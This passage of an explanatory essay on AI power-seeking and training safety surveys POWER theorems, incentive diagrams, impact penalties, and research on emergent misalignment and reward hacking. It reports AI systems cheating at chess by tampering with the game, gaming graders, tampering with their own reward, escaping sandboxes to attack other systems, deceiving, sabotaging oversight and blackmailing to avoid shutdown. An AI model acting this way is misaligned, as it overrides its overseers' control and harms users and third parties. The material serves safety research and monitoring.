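The theorem doesn't require rewards to be uniform or independent. If the first door's final state has a reward of 10 and the three behind the second door have 1, 2 and 3, the first door is best. Swapping the 10 and the 3 makes the second door best. Every assignment that favours the first door can be paired in this way with one that favours the second, so the first door can never be best in a majority of the rearrangements. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger set of options can't lose. In this example, the first door is best in six of the 24 rearrangements and the second in the other 18.

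However, the action that leads to more POWER isn't always best for most goals. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small world in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of reward functions. The result about shutdown still holds because shutdown cuts off all the other final states at once.

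### Tracing the path to the reward

The POWER theorem is about large sets of reward functions, but a developer usually wants to know about one particular task. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for a single task. A developer can draw a diagram of the system's decision, its reward, and everything else that matters, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. The task can give the system an incentive to control a variable X only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward. Without such a path, either the system can't affect X or controlling X doesn't change its reward.

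Everitt and colleagues prove that if there is a path, some choice of numbers will produce such an incentive, and that no choice will if there isn't. A path therefore means the incentive is possible, but the developer still has to find out whether it exists in the actual system and how strong it is.

A theorem prover might send its proof to a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, and get a reward if the checker accepts it. A mathematician may later read the proof, but their opinion doesn't affect the reward, so the prover has no incentive to flatter or mislead anyone. Proving theorems therefore looks like an ideally safe task, and in this closed setup it may be one.

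An AI built to prove theorems works only on pure mathematics, but an internet connection can give it new ways to pursue its reward, some of them harmful. It could rent or seize more computers to search for longer, which raises its chance of finding a proof. If an operator can stop the search, influencing the operator's decision could also help it get the reward. If it can alter the files of the program that checks its proofs, it may get the reward without proving anything.

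A news recommender that is rewarded for clicks can influence later clicks by changing the reader's opinions, since the articles it shows affect those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional reader's clicks may be easier to predict. If so, a recommender could gain clicks by showing articles that stir up strong feelings.

In an invented example, a site's recommender shows a reader ten articles a day for two days. The reader clicks on 30% of balanced articles and at first on only 20% of inflammatory ones, but a day of inflammatory articles raises that 20% to 50%. Two days of balanced articles bring 3 + 3 = 6 clicks, while two days of inflammatory ones bring 2 + 5 = 7, so the recommender gets more clicks by changing what the reader responds to.

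Everitt and colleagues propose instead basing the recommender's reward on a separate model's predictions of what the original reader would have clicked on. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the reader, and in the example the balanced articles win by 6 to 4. It still covers the news and tries to show articles that people want. For this to work, the predictions must leave out the effect of earlier articles, for instance by estimating how many clicks each article would get if a reader saw it alone.

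| Task and reward | What the system might control | Path from decision to reward | Incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed prover, reward from a checker | A mathematician's opinion | None | No |
| Prover with internet access, same reward | Other people's computers | Computers → longer search → accepted proof | Yes |
| News recommender, reward from clicks | The reader's opinions | Articles → opinions → clicks | Yes |
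| News recommender, reward from the original reader's predicted clicks | The reader's opinions | None | No |

The test requires the developer to know the real causes and effects, because a missing arrow in the diagram can hide a dangerous incentive. It can't compare the strengths of two incentives. It also doesn't cover side effects. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions may still change them, just as a factory may pollute a river without gaining from the pollution. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives, which concern what would benefit the best possible policy, from intentions, which concern the reasons a particular agent chose its policy. A trained system may therefore not respond to an incentive that the diagram shows.

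### Limits on effort, reach and time

These examples suggest that a developer who wants a safe task should look at its limits before its topic. Suppose a prover has a 60% chance of finding a proof in an hour on its own machine and would have a 95% chance with a thousand more machines. If an accepted proof is worth 1 point, taking the machines gains the prover 0.35 points on average. Subtracting 0.001 points for each extra machine would take away 1 point, which is more than it gains. A one-hour deadline also removes the gain if getting the machines takes a day. If the prover can send only proofs, and only to the checker, it can't try to take the machines at all.

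These limits can fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them, though each also makes the system less useful. The charge for machines works only if the prover can't tamper with the meter that counts them, since a lower count would now mean a higher reward. A deadline does little if the prover can get what it needs quickly. A restriction on reach fails if the prover finds a flaw in the checker's software.

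A task with a good purpose still needs these limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent AI with the task of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds on them at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure. The harm comes from the demand for speed, the AI's access to every human body, and a goal that leaves out the patients' welfare.

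Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a weak AI told to filter spam from an account would just sort the messages, but a powerful one could achieve the same goal by shutting down the internet. They also note that an AI could cure a person's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. If designers add exceptions to the goal, such as "and don't kill anyone", the list has to keep growing as the AI gains more ways to act.

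### Penalising a large impact

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore try to limit effects in general, so that goals like these become safe even for a very powerful AI. They write the AI's overall goal as

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They also want u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Suppose that u can't exceed 1 and that μ is 1. A modest plan that scores 0.9 on the task with an impact of 0.05 gets 0.85 overall. A sweeping plan that scores a perfect 1 with an impact of 20 gets −19. If u instead counted paperclips without limit, a billion paperclips would easily outweigh the penalty.

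Measuring the AI's impact requires another world to compare with. Armstrong and Levinstein choose one in which the AI never turned on. They imagine sending the signal to start it along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Their impact measure, R, is how much the likely future if the signal gets through differs from the likely future if the gas blocks it. They would also hide the AI from people at first, so that news of its existence didn't change the world.

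The difference is hard to define. Everything an AI does has some physical effect, and small effects can grow. If the AI makes a voter's breakfast and this tips a close election, Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count the result as its impact, because nobody could have predicted it. Their measures therefore compare probabilities of future events. One uses billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would probably change many of them, while an AI that filtered a few messages would change hardly any in a predictable way. Another measure is how much evidence a future observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever been turned on.

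The details of such a measure matter. One formula that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest divides possible futures into cells, one for each combination of values of the chosen facts, and takes R to be the largest change in the probability of any single cell. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 cells without the AI, and in any of 1,000 entirely different cells with it. No cell's probability has changed by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001, even though the future is now certain to fall in a different cell. Adding up the changes over all the cells would detect this. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could work, and they present the measures as proposals to develop further.

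The penalty also discourages useful work, since a cure for a common disease would change the world a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest narrow loopholes that would let an otherwise low-impact AI have a particular large effect that people want, though each loophole needs careful checking. They acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI might take control and set all the chosen facts to their expected values, so the measure has to stop it before it reaches that point. The proposal is useful here mainly as an alternative to choosing a topic, because it tries to make work on paperclips, spam and cancer safe with one general restriction.

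### Objections to the theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that neither the informal argument nor the theorems show that AI systems are likely to seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. He separates three claims: power might help with many goals, many agents might therefore pursue it, and they might pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He agrees that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI with several values might likewise refuse to take power at other people's expense.

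A supporter of the argument can reply that this depends on the AI having those other values, which is what developers are trying to ensure. Thorstad accepts that training can produce flawed goals, but he denies that anyone has shown the flaws will be large enough for the argument to succeed. He also thinks language models understand instructions too well to make the mistake Russell describes. When he asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cure, it refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is some evidence of moral understanding, but a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it does in the middle of a long task.

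Thorstad's objections to the theorem are more technical. He argues it mostly supports a claim about shutdown. Turner and colleagues themselves call it a conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense. POWER means the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even randomly chosen desires favour some kinds of choices, including ones that leave less to chance and ones that preserve the agent's desires. Thorstad reads Gallow as also finding a tendency to keep options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

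One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it always does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose the first of the two doors leads to nine kinds of sheep-counting instead of one shutdown state. Nine of the twelve final states are then behind that door, so the best policy takes it three times in four. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But a sensible agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states isn't a good guide to what it would do about shutdown either.

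The objection shows that the argument depends heavily on letting each state have its own reward. If all nine sheep-counting states must share one reward, the first door is again best only one time in four. So it matters which differences between states can affect a real reward. A prover's reward depends on whether it finds a proof, which it can do only while it is running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown regardless of how we count states.

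Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Training, like upbringing, makes some values far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that avoids bad forms of power-seeking. In a forum comment, Jannes Elstner says that the theorems describe what happens when someone selects agents from a large collection, and don't prove that any one agent will seek power. He also points to work by Victoria Krakovna that extends the theorems towards particular trained agents.

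Thorstad's criticism does little to support choosing a peaceful domain, however. He disputes the claim that AI systems will probably go far enough to disempower humanity, but a much weaker claim is enough to undermine the proposal: that a peaceful task can still reward taking computers or avoiding shutdown. He also relies on AI systems learning good values from a wide range of human text. A system trained only on mathematics would lack that source of values, so it would need tighter limits on what it can do.

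The theorems also assume that an agent always finds the best possible policy. Trained models may instead follow habits from training, miss profitable plans, or stop when a task looks finished. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the world, which their model doesn't allow for. They still expect the main conclusions to carry over, because RL research aims to bring policies closer to optimal. This is a reason to expect the problem to grow as systems improve, but it is a weak basis for predicting what any current model will do. However, a system can find a harmful shortcut without planning perfectly, as long as the shortcut is easier than the task.

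### Cheating at chess

In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win against a powerful chess program and let them act on the computer where the game was running. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, often tampered with the game instead of playing normally, though nobody had suggested it. Older language models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

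The causal-path test fits this result. The models could affect the game through legal moves or through the computer, and either path could lead to a recorded win. An ordinary chess program can only make legal moves. Against such a strong opponent, legal moves were unlikely to win, which made the other path more attractive.

The models' behavior was far less extreme than that of Omohundro's robot, since they did not gather resources or resist shutdown. The instruction to win may also have left unclear what was allowed, and a model could have treated the open access as part of the puzzle. Earlier training that rewarded success by any route may also have caused the cheating, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Explicitly forbidding tampering would test whether unclear instructions were the cause, and using a weaker opponent would show whether the models cheat even when they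 could win fairly.

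## How narrow training changes a model's wider conduct

The chess experiment left open whether earlier training had taught the models to cheat. Fine-tuning experiments show that training can have this kind of effect, since a few thousand bad examples in one subject can make a language model behave badly in many others. The subject matters less than what the examples show the model doing. Training on wrong answers in mathematics has made models behave badly elsewhere, while training on insecure code written for a classroom mostly has not.

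### Insecure code and the teaching control

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training examples.

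How often this happened depended on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that 20% of answers were misaligned on the eight questions Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% were on the 48 questions it had registered in advance. The second figure is the fairer estimate, though 6% is still high for a model that people ask for advice.

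Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. Betley's team suggested that the second control caused little misalignment because a well-meaning assistant would also have written the code for that purpose.

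An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a model answers as a careful assistant rather than a malicious one. A careful assistant slips an unrequested flaw into its code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. One flawed example makes the malicious character 50 times more likely relative to the careful one, which brings the odds to 99 to 50. A second example brings them to 99 to 2,500. But if a teacher has asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. Training doesn't literally involve this calculation, but it does strengthen whatever makes the training answers more likely.

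On this reasoning, training a model on a violent game may be safer than training it on a peaceful one that rewards cheating. A well-meaning player will shoot in a shooting game that everyone has agreed to play, so shooting is little evidence of the player's character. Secretly moving a chess piece is more like writing the insecure code, because a well-meaning player wouldn't do it. But the model has to see the setting. If its training shows only an order to kill someone and a reward for obeying, the model can't tell that the killing is part of a game.

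The argument applies only to systems that have already learned how different kinds of people behave, as language models have from human text. The apple-gathering agents in Leibo's experiment learned from reward alone, so a legitimate setting would have made no difference to them.

### Conduct that returns with its setting

Dubiński and colleagues later found that training on the teaching control's data can also lead to misaligned answers. They fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on that data, and it answered the usual questions well. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to each question, the rate of misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%. The note had no such effect on a model trained on secure code, so the wording alone did not cause the change. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

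The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to dilute or repair bad training data. In one test they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In another they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations. They also wrote a set of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Cue that recalls the training data | Misaligned answers with the cue |
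|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | A note about a class | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer as a piece of Python | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | Answer as a piece of Python | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | Answer as a piece of Python | 0.41% |
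| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | The sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

The recipe model gave a harmless answer when a user said they felt bored on a road trip, but a misaligned one 8.7% of the time when the user said they felt bored on a fishing trip. The misaligned answers went beyond poisonous recipes, so the model had learned something broader than the recipes but associated it with the sea. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

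For violent games, a legitimate setting may therefore limit where bad conduct appears without removing it. A model trained on a war game might behave well in every ordinary conversation but badly when a real officer asks for a plan in words similar to the game's. None of these studies tested a war game, so this is a prediction from the classroom result. A developer could check it with test questions that resemble the game.

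### Bad advice and harmless cheating

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. (This is not the Turner who worked on the POWER theorem.) Some of the advice was quite dull. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a medical example in which the assistant tells a blood donor that a new exercise routine and supplements rule out donating for at least six months.

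These data sets worked better than insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent. Coherence matters because a model that has broken down may produce alarming sentences by chance.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked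 for ways to make money quickly.

Education, healthcare and science are also the applications Goertzel recommends. A developer who followed his advice but trained on poor answers could end up with a worse model than one who chose a less admirable subject and trained on correct ones. The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them.

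The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is a single number, so the model had not copied its wider misconduct from bad examples written by others.

*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), tested whether the training examples had to be harmful to cause broader misalignment. They fine-tuned models on reward hacking in harmless tasks, where a cheat might be stuffing an essay with the keywords that a grader counts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, the training still led to broader misalignment, with stronger effects in larger models and weak or absent ones in two Qwen models.

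Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model scored zero on their main test of broad misalignment, but it became more deceptive, made more things up and sabotaged human oversight more often. So training a model to cheat in harmless ways can lead to worse conduct, but that conduct may resemble cheating more than cruelty, in which case a test for cruelty will miss it.

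### Cheating in a company's own training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, then trained them with reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own products. The models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work, and behaved as if they shared their trainers' aims when they did not.

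Anthropic reduced the wider misconduct in three ways: by preventing the cheating, by adding varied safety training, or by telling the model during training that the cheat was acceptable. The third, called inoculation prompting, works on the same principle as the teaching control. The model still cheats, but it no longer breaks a rule by doing so, so training is less likely to strengthen a dishonest character.

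Dubiński and colleagues tested how well this protection holds. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction that described it as a model that gives wrong answers to trivia but is truthful about everything else. After training, the model behaved well when the instruction was removed. When the instruction was present, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on wrong answers it wrote itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. RL also trains a model on its own outputs, so the lower figure is the better guide to Anthropic's case. Even that figure is not very reassuring, because the instruction described the model as truthful outside trivia.

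Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The models learned to cheat consistently, but their wider misconduct was only partial. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an even weaker effect. The difference may come from the models, the environments or the synthetic documents, so Anthropic's 2025 study doesn't show that cheating always leads to wider misconduct.

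Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a larger experiment. The company published it at the end of August, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic normally tries to find and remove opportunities to cheat in training, but it suspected that some had remained and contributed to the incidents. It therefore trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its real training environments that allowed cheating. In each, either a model had cheated during a real training run or a review had found a way to cheat.

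In simulated cybersecurity tests, this model broke out of its permitted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answers. It also tampered with its own reward and gave out dangerous information when that would satisfy a grader. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack before the extra training. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same simulations.

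But the model appeared well behaved when the test had no clear grader or when misbehaving wouldn't raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This differs from the insecure-code model, which gave malicious answers that gained it nothing. The new model's conduct is consistent with a goal of scoring well on whatever task it has. Such a model could behave well in a conversation about medicine but be dangerous in a hospital that scored it on the number of patients discharged.

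That also makes the problem hard to find. Qi and colleagues say ordinary tests of behaviour showed little sign of it. In a later assessment of its summer incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe in its own models.

The experiment is limited evidence about cause. A language model simulated the results of every action, so no real system was under attack. The 80 environments also contained a higher concentration of opportunities to cheat than normal training does. Comparing the model before and after the extra training doesn't separate the effect of cheating from that of the rest of the training. Training on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would help isolate the effect of cheating. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating was the only cause of the incidents.

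### Why narrow data spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, each usually active on a recognisable kind of text. They looked for patterns that had grown stronger after training on bad answers. The most influential one was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

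One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from human text in its first stage of training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, so the model also picks up their other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of o3-mini models trained on wrong answers, which supports this explanation. It also easily explains the teaching control, since a teacher's helper is a different character from a saboteur.

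Another explanation is that training tends to favor the rule that is easiest to learn. A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about everything or only about medicine. Both rules fit the examples equally well, but the narrow one needs an extra condition. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the broad rule was easier to learn and more stable. This could also explain the fish recipe result. The training data there included safe dishes, which a broad rule would not fit, so the model may have learned a condition that kept its bad conduct mostly to topics related to the sea.

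Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrower solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed during training. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for a run that learned the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. Once they had collected enough answers, no run stood out. This suggests that simple adjustments won't produce a narrow solution, though another method might. The idea is also compatible with the persona account, because the broad solution could be a bad character.

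Li and colleagues dispute the persona account more directly. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning examples, then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the fine-tuning examples. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew and 0 would mean that the two had no consistent relation. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

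When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, distance no longer consistently predicted the harm. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching on a general evil character. They also took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction of internal activity they associated with misalignment. The share of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction they had found in the insecure-code version of the same model, the share rose to 15.3%. If both data sets had strengthened one shared character, the second removal should have lowered the share too.

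This counts against a single evil persona, but less against personas in general. A model might learn to play a bad character only in contexts that resemble its training, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. The correlation also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the correlation look less noisy than it would for single prompts. Open-ended prompts were closer to the three data sets, out of four, that contained advice, so some of the pattern may reflect how much freedom a prompt gave the model to misbehave.

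Anyone choosing training tasks should test for harm differently depending on which account is right. If training gives the model a bad character that affects its behavior generally, a handful of general questions may reveal it. But if the harm weakens as prompts become less like the training data, developers need to test the subjects and formats closest to that data, including ones that ordinary users rarely bring up.

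### How common the effect is

Many fine-tuned models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code, then had each version complete 240 neutral sentences about topics such as power, deception and betrayal. They counted a model as affected if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others met it in one run.

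Misalignment was rare partly because the models were trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical data. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice and as code, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. A survey that trains models on only one data set can therefore make the problem look rarer than it is.

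Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training to see when the misalignment appeared. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later. Five of the seven runs that became misaligned had a safe stopping point at which the model had already learned at least 90% of the task. Intermediate copies of GPT-4o were not available, but using much smaller training steps removed about three quarters of its misalignment with little loss in task performance.

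Stopping early takes little effort, but the developer must first suspect the data and test for misalignment during training. A model that seems well behaved when stopped early may also still be misaligned. Under prompts designed to provoke bad conduct, one early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model. In Zhang and colleagues' models, misalignment mostly rose steadily as the models fitted the bad data better, which leaves no obvious safe point to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, for models trained on medical data, stopping early could avoid a rise in untruthful answers in only two thirds of cases.

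The most systematic controls come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets that cause misalignment. For 12 of these, they built a benign version with the same prompts but well-behaved answers. They then tested the models for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on about 3,200 items, and left out any item whose subject matched the training data.

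The benign twins showed almost no increase in misconduct, which is good evidence that the effect comes from the bad answers rather than their subject or fine-tuning itself. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per data set, so individual results could change if the training were repeated. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues had noticed this earlier. Their insecure-code models talked more about control and violating privacy, while their bad-advice models gave users harmful recommendations.

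Training a model on good answers about a harmless subject may not be quite enough to keep it aligned. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused misalignment, as expected, but the highest-rated ones also caused some. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after brief training on benign human writing. Training on text unlike a model's own may weaken some of its earlier safety training, even if the text is harmless.

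### Whether good conduct spreads too

The benign twins show that training on peaceful work did no harm, but not that it improved the models' conduct. The models already behaved well on nearly all the test questions, so good medical advice could not improve them much. To see good conduct spread, researchers need to start with a model that behaves badly more often.

Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The health result is the closest thing here to what Goertzel hopes for, since training on ordinary good work in medicine improved answers on other subjects. But GPT-4o had been through safety training before it saw the insecure code, so a few examples may have been enough to restore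 its earlier character, and the result doesn't show that health advice could have created that character. Dubiński and colleagues also found traces of the misalignment after far more corrective training.

Wang and colleagues, however, report a case in which harmless training data strengthened an existing fault. One version of GPT-4o, which had learned never to refuse a request, sometimes suggested suicide to users who had not raised it. It did so more often after further training on benign human data.

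*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tests whether good conduct spreads, using a similar model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned it to respond well to requests involving harassment and illegal activity. Its conduct improved on a broad set of safety tests, including tests for kinds of harm that they had removed from the training data. This held for all four sets of principles they used to write the good answers: one based on duties, one on consequences, one on virtues, and one that makes the AI serve the good of humanity. The improvement spread significantly further with some sets than with others.

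Anthropic has reported larger effects in its own models. *Teaching Claude why* describes tests in which a model in a fictional scenario has a chance to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training Claude on examples of it behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values, misconduct fell to 3%. Anthropic then achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, using material unlike the tests, in which users facing ethical dilemmas received thoughtful advice. In another test, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

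Training on advice about dilemmas gave the most useful result for the proposal, because the model learned to advise other people and then acted better itself. However, none of this training was limited to one peaceful occupation, and all of it was explicitly about right and wrong. Anthropic was also testing its own models. The evidence is fairly good that lessons in conduct can change how a model acts in situations they didn't cover, but much weaker that training on a harmless subject, without such lessons, improves a model's character.

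Goertzel's comparison with raising a child also assumes that good early influences last. Anthropic found that models with better initial training kept their lead through a later stage of RL, but that stage was also meant to make them harmless. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the later training was bad. It compares four models whose first stage of training used different material, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs. That model behaved better at first. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became misaligned, and the model trained on the extra text had no consistent advantage.

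## How developers check the tasks they train on

Good early training doesn't reliably protect a model, so a developer has to check its later training too. In RL, that means checking a large and changing collection of environments. Anthropic explained how it does this in its account of 31 August 2026, which also reported the 80-environment experiment. The company is describing its own work there, though it admits several failures.

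### From warning to repair

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat. Since then, it has been building tools to monitor what its models learn in reinforcement learning. It started with a handful of classifiers, programs that sort text or behaviour into categories. These grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs.

When the automated review flags an environment, a person decides whether the warning is valid. If it is, the environment needs repair, often by the people who built it. Under rules Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, the repaired version must pass review again, a step called re-certification, before it can be used in another training run.

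Some problems show up only in the model's behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from other environments that did mention one. The model had also learned to increase a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model from before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

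By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, partly because a person had to judge every warning. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers use this reasoning to catch cheating, and they avoid training on it because that could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. MIRI's survey of cheating by AI systems, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale.

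In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, set a common specification for environments and rewards, and asked the environments' owners to test and fix them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after they were fixed.

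That figure doesn't show how many faults the review missed. Suppose that 125 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and that automated review flags 80% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones. Reviewers receive 100 valid warnings and about 44 false alarms. If they wrongly dismiss one valid warning in ten, 10 flawed environments stay in use, along with the 25 that the automated review missed. Anthropic says its reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and that other flawed environments escaped detection altogether. It says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

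After disclosing its cybersecurity incidents in July, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which models work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Anthropic had to design the new monitor so that training wouldn't reward models for evading it. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review or a better monitor.

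### What a broken task rewards

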